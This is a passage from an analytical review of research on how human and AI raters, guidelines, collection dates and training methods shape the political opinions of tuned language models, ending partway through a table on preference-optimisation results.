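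Tam also broke the activations into components and found five with clear political content, including one for attacks on Joe Biden and one for progressive advocacy. These components were occasionally active in the base model but never in the tuned one. Pushing the activations along them made the base model write partisan text. The same push moved the tuned model's internal score by the same amount, but its text stayed balanced. Tam concludes that tuning disconnected the partisan structure from the output without removing it.

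This makes it hard to attribute a model's opinions to either pretraining or post-training alone. The model learned both partisan voices from its pretraining text, and post-training affected which of them users hear. A tuned model's liberal answer could be an opinion the base model already expressed in some contexts, and feedback might only have made it the usual one. But the evidence comes from a single model, and Tam warns that the direction came from the tuned version, so the base model's scores on it do not measure partisanship reliably.

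Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may result from their question format. A model that must answer "agree" or "disagree" can't give a balanced response, and its forced choice may happen to be liberal. That could explain why the 8B model wrote even-handed text while its 70B relative gave liberal survey answers, but I don't think it can be the whole reason. Faulborn and colleagues let their models answer in free text, counted neutral answers as neutral, and still found a left lean in tuned models. However, their prompts asked models to react to a statement, which invites taking sides more than an unfinished sentence does.

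### Reward models

Reward models are closer to the raters because developers train them directly on ratings. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven publicly downloadable reward models. Elle had each model score every survey question paired with each of its answer options, then turned the scores into a distribution using the exponential formula that converts reward scores into odds. The questions included 493 from the Pew set and others from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated language models.

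Scores varied more between reward models than between demographic groups. On PRISM, the reward model that best matched respondents as a whole scored 0.930, and the worst scored 0.732. These figures use a different distance measure than the opinion alignment score does, because PRISM's options have no natural order. If raters' opinions passed straight into reward models, this spread would suggest that the rater pools differed greatly, but it could also come from the scale of the rewards. If one reward model scores two options 0.1 apart, they get probabilities of 52% and 48%. If another scores them 5 apart, they get 99% and 1%, even though both models rank the same option first.

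Elle therefore also ranked the groups within each model, and the rankings were much more stable. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.67 over all groups, 0.91 over income groups and only 0.42 over education groups, where 1 would mean an identical order. People with incomes under $30,000, Southerners and people with less formal education ranked well. Strongly ideological groups and some religious groups ranked badly.

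This is the reverse of the income pattern in text-davinci-003 and closely resembles that of davinci, which also best matched the poorest and least educated respondents. The reward models therefore provide no evidence that ratings favour well-off, educated people. OpenAI's ratings could still do so, since OpenAI did not use any of Elle's seven models. The similar rankings suggest that something common to the seven matters more than their particular raters. Candidates include the base models from which developers build reward models and the way the test turns scores into distributions.

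### Which survey year fits best

The most direct evidence on feedback date comes from *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, which used the 75 opinion questions that appear in all of waves 5, 6 and 7 of the World Values Survey (roughly 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022). The models included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, and both matched the latest wave more closely than the earlier two. The researchers suggest this may be because feedback came from contemporary annotators whose outlook matched recent public opinion, and because the growth of the mobile internet and social media made recent text more plentiful.

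The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It tested only tuned models, so it does not show whether their base models already matched the latest wave, as they should if recent text was the cause. None of the tuned models came with dated feedback. The prompt also asked each model to write out percentages based on its understanding of "how humans may respond", so recent poll reports in the training text could have produced the match.

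The choice of countries is a further problem. For each model, the researchers averaged over only those of the 66 countries and regions in wave 7 where its score came within 0.02 of the score that the average human distribution gets with the same country. They selected these countries using wave 7 data alone, then followed them back through the earlier waves. Six remained for GPT-5 (Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay) and seven for DeepSeek-R1. Three models had fewer than five and were dropped.

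Most models fell below the benchmark for most countries, so the countries that passed were largely ones where the model did unusually well in wave 7. Such a filter can create a trend by itself. If a model fits all three waves equally well, and its score with each country in each wave is drawn at random from 0.82, 0.85 and 0.88, then the countries that scored 0.88 in wave 7 will average 0.85 in the other two waves, and the model will appear to fit recent opinion best. The effect is probably smaller in real scores, because a country that fits well in one wave will tend to fit well in others. The filter also removed countries where a model beat the benchmark by more than 0.02, which may be why the United States is missing from GPT-5's list, so the direction of the bias is less certain for that model. Running the comparison on every country, or choosing the countries from wave 5 instead, would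 show how much of the trend remains.

The paper also found less variation between countries in the latest wave and interpreted this as better coverage of contemporary opinion. Selecting countries for their similar results in that wave would also tend to reduce this variation.

Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ChronoCulture*, a benchmark covering 408 questions in 72 countries between 1985 and 2022, drawn from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. They too kept only the question-country combinations that each model predicted best, in their case 75%, but a combination could qualify by matching any survey year. When the prompt named no year, the newest survey was the closest match in only 46–48% of cases for all six models tested.

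Saha and colleagues take this to mean that models do not reliably reflect the latest opinions. The result is weaker evidence against a preference for recent years than it seems. If a question has two survey years, the newest would be the best match half the time by chance, and if it has four, a quarter of the time. Many questions have more than two, so 46–48% could still reflect a mild tilt towards the present, though it rules out a strong and general one.

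They also asked for predictions with the year stated. This tests something different from the default, because a model could have read a great deal about attitudes in 1999 and still answer like someone from 2022 unless told otherwise. Naming the year mostly didn't help. It improved 20–44% of predictions, depending on the model, and made a similar share worse. Among pairs of surveys in which opinion had clearly moved, both predictions were closer to the same year's survey in 80–87% of pairs, and each prediction was closer to its own year's survey in only 9–15%. For example, Canadian attitudes to abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama-3.3-70B's predictions for the two years were almost the same.

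The exception was very large changes in opinion, where naming the older year helped all six models on average. The models usually got the direction of large shifts right but underestimated their size. Saha and colleagues report that a concurrent study by Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, which placed countries on a two-dimensional map of cultural values, also found that models capture only part of the change.

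So a model's match with a recent survey is little evidence of whether it could describe an older one, and setting the date back in the prompt will not recover what the model would have answered with older feedback. Both studies also asked about other people's answers, and neither measured the default opinion a user would get from a tuned model, which is what the feedback date is supposed to change.

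### From a finished model back to a cause

The comparisons of base and tuned versions come closest to showing a cause, because both versions share the same pretraining text. Differences come from post-training, or from base models handling survey questions badly. But post-training introduces newer feedback, a rater pool, guidelines and often AI feedback at once.

Aldahoul and colleagues found that Llama, Qwen and Falcon models all ended up with opinions near those of strong Democrats, although their developers are Meta in the United States, Alibaba in China and a research institute in Abu Dhabi. One unusual group of raters is unlikely to explain all three results, unless the developers hired similar people. Similar guidelines or AI feedback from the same few models could explain the agreement. The feedback date could too, since all three developers released these models in the second half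 of 2024.

If newer feedback were the cause, the shift from base to tuned model should be largest on questions where public opinion moved most. Young raters could produce a similar pattern where younger cohorts drove the change, so finding it would not settle the cause. An equally large shift on questions where opinion hardly moved would count against feedback date as the explanation. Saha and colleagues sorted their questions by how far opinion had moved but did not compare base models with tuned ones. Aldahoul and colleagues had base models and surveys from two years, but they built a separate scale for each year and did not ask which year the models fitted better.

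## What is documented about raters, collection dates and guidelines

To attribute a model's opinions to its raters, we need to know who the raters were, and developers rarely publish that. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each described the raters for an early assistant. A third record, the fullest of the three, comes from PRISM, an academic project that collected ratings of language models in late 2023.

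### Who the raters were

Ouyang and colleagues sent a voluntary, anonymous survey to their contractors, who numbered about 40, and 19 answered. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) surveyed two groups of Anthropic's crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The 28 "select" workers regularly received high-priority tasks. The 115 general workers mostly did red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful answers).

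| | Under 35 | 65 or over | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 19 respondents | 74% | 0% | 89% |
| Anthropic, 115 general workers | 25% | 2% | 64% |
| Anthropic, 28 select workers | 46% | 0% | 71% |
| US adults | about 30% | about 22% | over a third |

The last row rounds US Census Bureau figures and counts degrees among people aged 25 and over.

Raters are usually described as "young, educated and liberal". "Educated" fits every group in the table. "Young" fits OpenAI's respondents and, less strongly, Anthropic's select workers. It does not fit the general workers, although hardly any of them were over 65.

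None of the three projects asked its raters about politics, so calling them liberal is a guess. The guess is reasonable for Anthropic's workers, because most were based in the United States and American graduates tend to be more liberal than other Americans. It is much weaker for OpenAI's raters. Among the survey respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, which works out at three Americans. Santurkar and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with groups of Americans, so explaining the models' match with US liberals by the raters' politics requires assuming that Filipino and Bangladeshi graduates judge answers much as American liberals do.

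OpenAI's contractor pool was younger and better educated than US adults, even under the least favourable assumptions about the 21 or so contractors who did not answer its survey. If all of them were 35 or older, 35% of the pool would still have been under 35, and if all of them were younger, 88% would. By the same reasoning, between 43% and 95% of the pool had a degree.

Headcounts can also be misleading, because some raters do far more work than others. When Bai and colleagues first looked for their most prolific workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can weight the ages in the table by the number of ratings each person gave.

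A demographic table also leaves out how a developer chose among applicants. OpenAI had applicants judge text that could provoke strong feelings, including political text, and rank answers. It looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on both tasks. Two graduates of the same age and nationality could therefore have had very different chances of being hired, depending on how closely they agreed with the researchers. Anthropic instead spot-checked its workers' writing, and its researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

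Ouyang and colleagues checked in two ways how much the choice of raters mattered. They hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. They also split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy for the groups they were trained on and 69.6% for the group left out. So replacing some raters with others from the same vendors made little difference. The checks are weak evidence about opinions, though, because nearly half of the prompts asked for a piece of writing and few were about politics.

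*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) used a much broader pool of 1,500 English speakers, who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Two samples of 300 people each matched the UK and US censuses on age, gender and ethnicity, apart from some skew that the researchers partly corrected, so "young" describes those 600 people poorly. The researchers recruited the rest through 33 separate studies in other countries, balancing each by gender where they could.

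Kirk and colleagues describe the whole pool as skewed towards White, Western and educated people. It is also less geographically diverse than its number of countries suggests, since 94% of the participants from the Middle East were Israeli. The US sample is representative of American adults on the three traits the researchers matched, but they did not match education, and they could not match politics because they did not ask about it.

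### Dates, platforms and rater identities

| | When collected | Platform or vendor | Ratings public? | Raters linked to ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | before March 2022 | Upwork, Scale AI | no | no |
| Anthropic | before April 2022 | Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Upwork | yes | no |
| PRISM | 22 November to 22 December 2023 | Prolific | yes | yes |

The first two dates are only the months in which the papers appeared. Anthropic's public files contain pairs of preferred and rejected conversations, with no date or worker listed for any pair. The data are divided into three tranches, though, which show the order of collection. In the first, workers rated an early model. In the second, they rated a stronger system that generated several answers and kept the best-scoring ones. In the third, collected over about five weeks, they rated models that Anthropic retrained roughly weekly.

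A difference in ratings between the first and last tranches could come from the date, the people or the models. Bai and colleagues warn that the mix of workers was "not held fixed" and that the quality of the workers probably improved. The answers they rated also improved.

PRISM's ratings were all collected within a single month, so the date of any rating is known closely enough for a comparison across years. The date also affected the topics. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, some participants discussed Christmas plans and others the Israel–Palestine conflict. Because raters wrote their own prompts, a later round would probably cover different topics even if nobody's opinions had changed.

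Each PRISM rating carries a pseudonymous identifier that links it to the rater's survey answers. Using these identifiers, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants after two years for *PRISM-X* and matched their new judgments to the old ones. The published OpenAI and Anthropic records do not allow this. But the returning PRISM raters were two years older and held new conversations with different models, so a change in their scores would not measure a change in their opinions.

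Platforms matter because a change of vendor usually alters the date and the rater pool together. In the invented example from earlier, approval of a policy rose from 60% to 70% among under-35s and from 40% to 50% among older people between 2014 and 2022. If a developer's 2014 raters had the age mix of OpenAI's respondents, 54.7% of them would approve. If the developer then switched vendors and its 2022 raters had the age mix of Anthropic's general workers, 55.0% would approve. The ratings would show almost no change, although approval had risen ten points in every age group. With the two pools in the opposite order, approval would rise from 45.0% to 64.7%, about twice the real change.

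A rater pool can also change while the vendor stays the same. Anthropic tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers, judged their work poorer on spot checks, and kept to US workers with the platform's "Masters" qualification. It made this choice without a systematic study, and the choice also determined the nationality of most raters. Changing only how raters are paid could also change whose opinions fill the data. Mechanical Turk paid by the task, which rewarded speed, while Upwork allowed hourly pay. The two platforms supplied similar numbers of select workers, but those from Mechanical Turk usually produced 80–85% of a week's comparisons.

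The vendor also has some control over the collection date. Lambert notes that data companies schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a developer can't always postpone collecting ratings.

### How guidelines can look like demographics

Suppose that, without instructions, 70% of liberal raters and 30% of conservative raters prefer the more liberal of two answers. An evenly split pool will then prefer it 50% of the time. If an instruction happens to settle one in five comparisons in favour of the liberal answer, whoever is rating, that rate rises to 76% among liberals (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7), 44% among conservatives and 60% in the pool. A pool with three liberals for every conservative and no such instruction would also prefer the liberal answer 60% of the time.

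The two pools look the same from the ratings alone. Reweighting the first pool to match the public would change nothing, because it already matches. A researcher who knew the raters' politics could tell the pools apart, because the instruction narrows the gap between liberals and conservatives from 40 points to 32, while hiring more liberals leaves it at 40. However, politics is the only trait that none of the three projects recorded.

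Real instructions contain rules that could work in this way. Under the guidelines from Ouyang and colleagues, an answer is harmful if it involves "using biased language against a particular group". Americans disagree about what counts as biased, so a rater who applies the rule broadly will reject some conservative answers on race, gender or immigration, whatever the rater's own views. In the section on truthfulness, one example is a user asking why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and the answer should reject the premise. That instruction is correct, and a conservative rater should follow it too, but it lowers the ratings of answers that accept a story that circulated mainly on the right.

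Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that writing these instructions aligned the model with their own preferences as well as the raters'. Anthropic gave its workers more freedom, largely letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. But it also told them that "lying isn't helpful", and that the assistant should be polite and should "never condone obviously bad or illegal behavior". It sent the select workers guidance and discussed difficult cases with them on Slack, a workplace chat service.

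PRISM gave raters no guidelines on what made a good answer, so it comes closest to showing their own preferences. Their choices were still limited to the opinions that the 21 models expressed, and many of those models had already been tuned.

### The room left for judgment

However detailed the instructions, they leave some decisions to the rater. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how many. They took 21 principles for a chatbot's behaviour, the starting list of an earlier project on learning such principles from users, and had GPT-4o judge which of two answers followed each principle better, with "neither" as an option. For any pair of answers there are three possible outcomes:

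- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer and no principle favours the other.
- Conflict: some principles favour one answer and some the other.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

Raters need to use their judgment when principles conflict or when none favors either response. Buyl and colleagues found conflict in 15–20% of pairs in two public datasets, one of them the harmlessness half of Anthropic's ratings. In these pairs, a rater effectively ranks the principles, for instance by putting the avoidance of harm above helpfulness. Conservative and liberal raters could rank them differently while both following the instructions, so rater demographics could have the largest effect in these pairs.

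Raters sometimes chose against the principles even when the principles agreed with each other. They did so in 28.9% of these pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other dataset, from Peking University. Reward models fine-tuned on Anthropic's ratings went against the consensus in about 22%, so they had learned much of the same behaviour.

Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which is a strong word because the raters had never seen the principles. Anthropic collected the ratings by early 2022, and GPT-4o came out in 2024. Some of the 28.9% is probably due to careless rating, and some may be due to a later model applying its standard to earlier work. GPT-4o's own mistakes in applying the principles would also add to the figure.

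### Guidelines have dates

Ouyang and colleagues write that the instructions for InstructGPT's raters "evolved over the course of the project". Raters initially had to mark whether an answer was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. The researchers also changed the raters' top priority from helpfulness when labelling the training data to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

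The published excerpts come from the instructions for the final evaluations, which were written later than the training instructions and had different priorities. The training instructions may also have included the rule about biased language, but the excerpts are not a reliable guide to what the model learned.

Such changes are normal. Lambert describes the first weeks of a typical contract as a period of calibration, when the developer and the vendor work out what they want from the ratings. Ratings from week one and week six would therefore differ in their instructions as well as their dates.

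In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announced a version built around five values, such as honesty and human agency, with much of the older style guidance removed. Ratings based on the September and November texts would follow different guidelines even if the same people gave them. Removing detailed rules also leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies the guidelines.

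### When the rater is a model

When a model rates answers, the facts worth recording are its developer, version, training cutoff and the prompt that tells it how to judge, since it has no age, nationality or schooling. If a developer runs the same version with the same prompt in 2024 and again in 2026, the ratings will be the same apart from random variation, however much public opinion has changed. For AI feedback, only the judge's training cutoff matters, not the date it produced the ratings.

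Replacing the judge with a newer version is a bigger change than switching vendors. The new model may have learned from newer text and from different raters working under different guidelines, and its developer may have disclosed none of this.

The prompt takes the place of rater guidelines, but some developers vary it from one rating to the next. Buyl and colleagues note that in Constitutional AI, the model draws one principle from the list each time it compares two answers. The model uses every principle over many comparisons, but when two conflict, the outcome depends partly on which one it drew.

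Models tend to apply principles more uniformly than people. In the test on Anthropic's data, DeepSeek-V3 went against the consensus in 15.6% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3%, compared with 28.9% for the human raters. GPT-4o did so in 0.65%, but its own judgments defined the consensus, so that figure mostly measures its agreement with itself. The drawback of uniformity is that one model's leaning affects every rating it gives, while individual raters' leanings can partly cancel out across a varied pool.

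A developer might try to restore the variety by giving the model a human profile. *PRISM-X* tested this by having GPT-4o impersonate each of the 530 returning participants in the same experiment. The simulated raters ranked the four models in roughly the same overall order as the real ones did, but on individual judgments they agreed with the real participants far less than those participants agreed with themselves. They also resembled one another too closely, chose different topics from the real participants, and were more easily swayed by where an answer appeared on the screen. Simulated raters are therefore a poor substitute for real ones in a study of population effects.

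According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and many teams new to this kind of training skip human ratings and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. Lambert adds that, apart from rating preferences, people now mainly supply prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

Very little human preference data is public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. The largest recent releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Olmo 3's preference data is public, but people made hardly any of the choices in it.

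## Training experiments that vary the raters or the training stage

A released model's raters, guidelines, feedback date and training method are already combined, but researchers who tune models themselves can change one of these and hold the others fixed. Some have changed the raters, which directly measures the population effect. Others have tracked a model's opinions through post-training to find out when they form. None of them varied only the feedback date, so the size of the period effect is still unknown.

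### Separate models for separate groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, the platform that supplied PRISM's raters. Of these, 563 lived in the United States and 525 in Germany. Between September 2024 and January 2025, each person rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The answers came from a single pool of 1,761, the prompts all concerned gender, and everyone read the same definitions. The groups therefore shared a date and a set of guidelines, which is necessary for measuring the effect of rater population.

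Ali and colleagues asked participants about their political leanings, which OpenAI, Anthropic and PRISM did not. About 54% called themselves liberal or rather liberal, and 19% conservative or rather conservative. About 73% were 40 or younger.

Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating, so where a woman had a 50% chance of choosing the higher rating, a man had about 45%. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of rating an answer as emotionally aware, meaning that it recognised the user's feelings, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. Liberals and conservatives did not differ detectably on toxicity, nor did Americans and Germans on any of the five qualities. People within a group also disagreed a lot. Agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, on a scale where 0 is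 chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Ali and colleagues then took equal numbers of ratings from each group and tuned separate copies of a model on them with DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini score the results from 0 to 1.

| Raters compared | Quality scored | Average difference between the tuned models |
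|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness as present or absent, so 0.049 means it found the quality in about five more answers per hundred. All three differences were statistically significant, and none appeared in the other quality. For example, tuning on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's did not detectably change emotional awareness.

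In all three comparisons, the better-scoring model was tuned on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more harshly. Women saw more toxicity than men, liberals saw less emotional awareness than conservatives, and White participants saw less than Black participants. Harsher raters may give a model a clearer signal about what to avoid. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini, the judge, rates emotional awareness more like liberal and White raters do, in which case the scores partly reflect that similarity. Two human experts agreed with it on 85% of a sample of 50 answers, but they may share its standard. Having conservative raters compare the liberal-tuned and conservative-tuned models would be a better test.

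These effects of the rater population are real, but they concern how a model answers. Nobody gave the tuned models an opinion survey, so the figures of 0.03 to 0.05 do not show how far the same raters would shift a model's views on topics such as taxation or abortion.

The biggest omission from Ali and colleagues' experiment is age, the rater trait most easily confused with the feedback date. Participants aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds than those aged 18 to 30 of giving a higher helpfulness rating, but age had no significant effect on the other four qualities, so Ali and colleagues did not tune separate models on young and old raters. They would also have struggled to find enough older raters, since only 46 participants were over 60. They did not record education, so the experiment tested only the political part of the usual description of raters as young, educated and liberal.

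### How developers combine ratings

The same study varied technical choices unrelated to who the raters are. The table shows the change in toxicity relative to the model before tuning, so a more negative number is a bigger improvement.

| How the ratings entered training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | −0.225 |
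| Two-point scale, every rating kept | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, ratings averaged | −0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one rating picked at random | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Moving from a two-point to a five-point scale made a difference of 0.044, slightly more than the 0.035 difference between women's and men's ratings. The handling of disagreement mattered much more. Keeping every rating beat majority voting by 0.084 and the unanimous-only rule by 0.203, nearly six times the gender difference. When Ali and colleagues trained for both qualities at once, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, cut it by only 0.020.

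Some of the difference in the table may come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so the unanimous-only set was small. But quantity can't be the main reason majority voting did worse, because averaging also leaves one label per answer and did almost as well as keeping every label.

Majority voting can also amplify a rater pool's existing lean. Suppose 60% of a pool would prefer the more liberal of two answers. The liberal answer wins 65% of the time if three raters vote on each pair, and 73% of the time if nine do. Two developers could therefore hire identical pools on the same day and still get training data that lean by different amounts, because they used different numbers of raters per pair.

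### Panels that match the US public

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested what happens when the rater pool looks like the public, rather than comparing groups. They used ratings from PRISM, which also surveyed its raters, and chose panels by sortition, a lottery with quotas used to select citizens' assemblies. The quotas matched the panel to US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its national share, so a group making up 20% of the public had to make up 18–22% of the panel. The largest panel they could build under these quotas had 145 of the 1,394 raters with usable ratings.

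Many different panels of 145 satisfy the quotas. The lottery gives each of them a probability, chosen to make the smallest chance that any rater has of selection as large as possible. Sana and colleagues used it in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' ratings. For the "soft panel", they kept everyone and gave each rater a weight:

training loss = (1/145) × Σ πᵢ × Lᵢ

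Here πᵢ is the probability that the lottery picks rater i, and Lᵢ is the model's average error in predicting that rater's choices. The probabilities add up to 145, the number of seats. An average rater has about a 10% chance of a seat, so someone from a scarce group whom the lottery picks half the time counts about five times as much. Because Lᵢ is an average, a person who gave 200 ratings has no more influence than an equally weighted person who gave 20. This keeps a few prolific raters from dominating the data, as they did in Anthropic's early collection.

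They tuned Llama base models with DPO and no SFT stage. For comparison, they also trained on all PRISM raters without weighting them, and on PRISM's own US sample. They evaluated the models against 75 chatbot rules from an earlier project, in which about 1,000 US adults, broadly representative of the country, had proposed rules and voted on them. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times, for 15,000 rankings.

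| Training data (8-billion-parameter model) | Raters | Comparisons | Average number of the four rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | 1.49 |

The order was the same for models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback brings a model closer to the values of a representative public.

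The size of the differences makes that conclusion less secure than the ranking suggests. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft panel's training loss is the average of the losses that all possible hard panels would produce. If representativeness explained the hard panel's lead, the soft panel should have done about as well. But the soft panel beat the unweighted model in only 52% of comparisons, while the hard panel beat the unweighted model in 62%. Even the soft panel's 52% may be partly due to giving each rater an equal voice, which the unweighted model did not do.

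Something other than balanced demographics must account for most of the hard panel's lead. It could be luck, since Sana and colleagues drew only one panel, or it could be the amount of training. Every model received 3,538 updates, which meant two passes through the full dataset but about twenty through the hard panel's much smaller one. Sana and colleagues retrained the hard-panel and US-sample models with fewer updates, so that their parameters moved about as far as those of the other models. The models ranked in the same order and the gaps shrank slightly, but the hard-panel model still made about twelve passes through its data. Training on 145 raters drawn at random, with no quotas, would show how much of the lead comes from the small dataset.

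Matching on seven attributes did not produce an American panel. Only 56 of the 145 members were in PRISM's US group, and 27 were in its UK group. A British retiree can fill the same quotas as an American retiree but disagree with them about guns or health insurance. The lottery also could not balance the panel's politics.

The score measures how well a model follows rules of conduct that Americans endorsed, as GPT-5.2 interprets them, not whether the model's opinions match a poll. A model that favours abortion rights and one that opposes them could follow the 75 rules equally well. Since all of the ratings come from the same month in late 2023, the comparison cannot show whether the feedback date matters.

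### Ratings of neutral conversations

Most feedback concerns ordinary requests, such as help with an email, where a rater's politics may never come up. Raters could still pass on their country's outlook indirectly, through small preferences in how an answer is phrased or structured. Two researchers at Stanford tested this in a small preliminary experiment. They took PRISM ratings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, and kept only conversations in which PRISM had not asked people to raise values or controversial subjects. They then used DPO to tune four copies of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, each on about 600 pairs from one country.

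The raters' style had a small effect on the models' writing. Across 30 neutral prompts, the US-tuned model used slightly more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the UK-tuned model used more question marks. Only these three of the 22 features measured differed reliably, and about one would be expected to differ by chance. A classifier using these features to identify which model had written a text was right 52.7% of the time (± 9.6 points), which is indistinguishable from chance.

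The models did not clearly take on the opinions of their own countries. The researchers gave all four models 2,556 questions from two international polls and measured how similar each model's answers were to each country's, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared each model's similarity to its own country with its average similarity to the other three. The differences were +0.022 for the US model, +0.021 for the UK model, −0.033 for Chile's and −0.016 for Mexico's, and none could be distinguished from zero.

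Four identical models would produce nearly the same pattern. All four tuned models matched American and British opinion at about 0.74 and Chilean and Mexican opinion at 0.70 to 0.72, probably because of what Qwen had learned in pretraining. If every model scored 0.74 for the first two countries and 0.71 for the others, the calculation would give +0.02 for the US and UK models and −0.02 for the other two, whatever the raters did. Comparing the models on the same surveyed country is more informative. On Chilean opinion, the UK-tuned model did slightly better than the Chilean-tuned one.

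The test was too small to rule out such transfer. It used a model with half a billion parameters and only 600 pairs, whereas developers use tens of thousands of pairs. Work on when a model's opinions form also gives a more general reason to expect ratings of neutral conversations not to change its opinions.

### SFT and the early formation of opinions

Bhatia and colleagues measured opinions repeatedly during post-training. They chose 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty, and took 50 questions on each from PRISM's prompts, such as whether a country should stop immigration. At each checkpoint the model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities over all its answers. A result of 0.2 support, 0.7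 neutral and 0.1 oppose on immigration would mean the model mostly avoids taking a side. The researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92%.

Unlike the opinion alignment score, this measure doesn't use a survey. It shows which way a model moved but not whose views it moved towards. The relevant results here are the change in each share between two checkpoints and how early in training that change happened.

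They ran SFT on four base models, two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3, with two public datasets of example answers. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that text-davinci-003 generated, starting from 175 examples written by people. Stances changed quickly with both datasets. When the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, the share of its answers on immigration that were neutral rose by 0.38, with almost all of the increase in the first 9% of training. When it trained on Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only 0.01, while the share of supportive answers rose by 0.15.

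The differences match the stances in the training data. GPT-4o classed 72% of the WildChat conversations on the 11 topics as neutral. In a sample of 500 neutral conversations, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced account. In Alpaca, 67% of the examples supported the topic. The topics include the death penalty and religion as well as gender equality, so Alpaca's supportive tone looks more like general agreeableness than a liberal lean, and Bhatia and colleagues interpret it that way. Both datasets were built to teach a model to follow instructions, and the stances in them were unplanned.

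### Why ordinary preference data has a weaker effect

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models with three preference optimization algorithms. PPO, the classic method, trains against a reward model and penalizes straying from the SFT model. DPO also keeps the SFT model as a reference. SimPO drops the reference and pushes the preferred answer's probability above the rejected one's by a fixed margin. The team used two public datasets, Anthropic's human ratings and UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from a model.

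The reported drift is minimal or absent. On abortion, the shares of the three stances barely changed with either dataset. The UltraFeedback figures are more mixed overall, and the table gives the change in the share of supportive answers.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Action on climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

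SimPO's shift of 0.27 on climate change is about 70% of the 0.38 that counts as large during SFT. All nine changes are positive, meaning toward support, which is the more liberal answer on each of these topics in American politics. So even standard preference data, with no human raters involved, can push a model in the liberal direction that studies of released models have found. OpenAI's models are another reason not to dismiss the preference stage, since their liberal lean grew when reinforcement learning was added.

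Bhatia and colleagues give a convincing explanation for the cases where the effect was small. They measured the stances of the preferred and rejected answers in both datasets and found little difference within most pairs. If a user asks about immigration and both answers mildly favour it, a conservative rater and a liberal rater could both pick the clearer one. Training on that choice would teach the model clarity rather than an opinion on immigration. Replacing the raters, or collecting the same kind of ratings five years later, would change little unless the answers took different sides.

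To test this, they had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. One version of the dataset always marked the supporting answer as preferred, and the other always marked the opposing answer. The table shows how much the share of the preferred stance rose in the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
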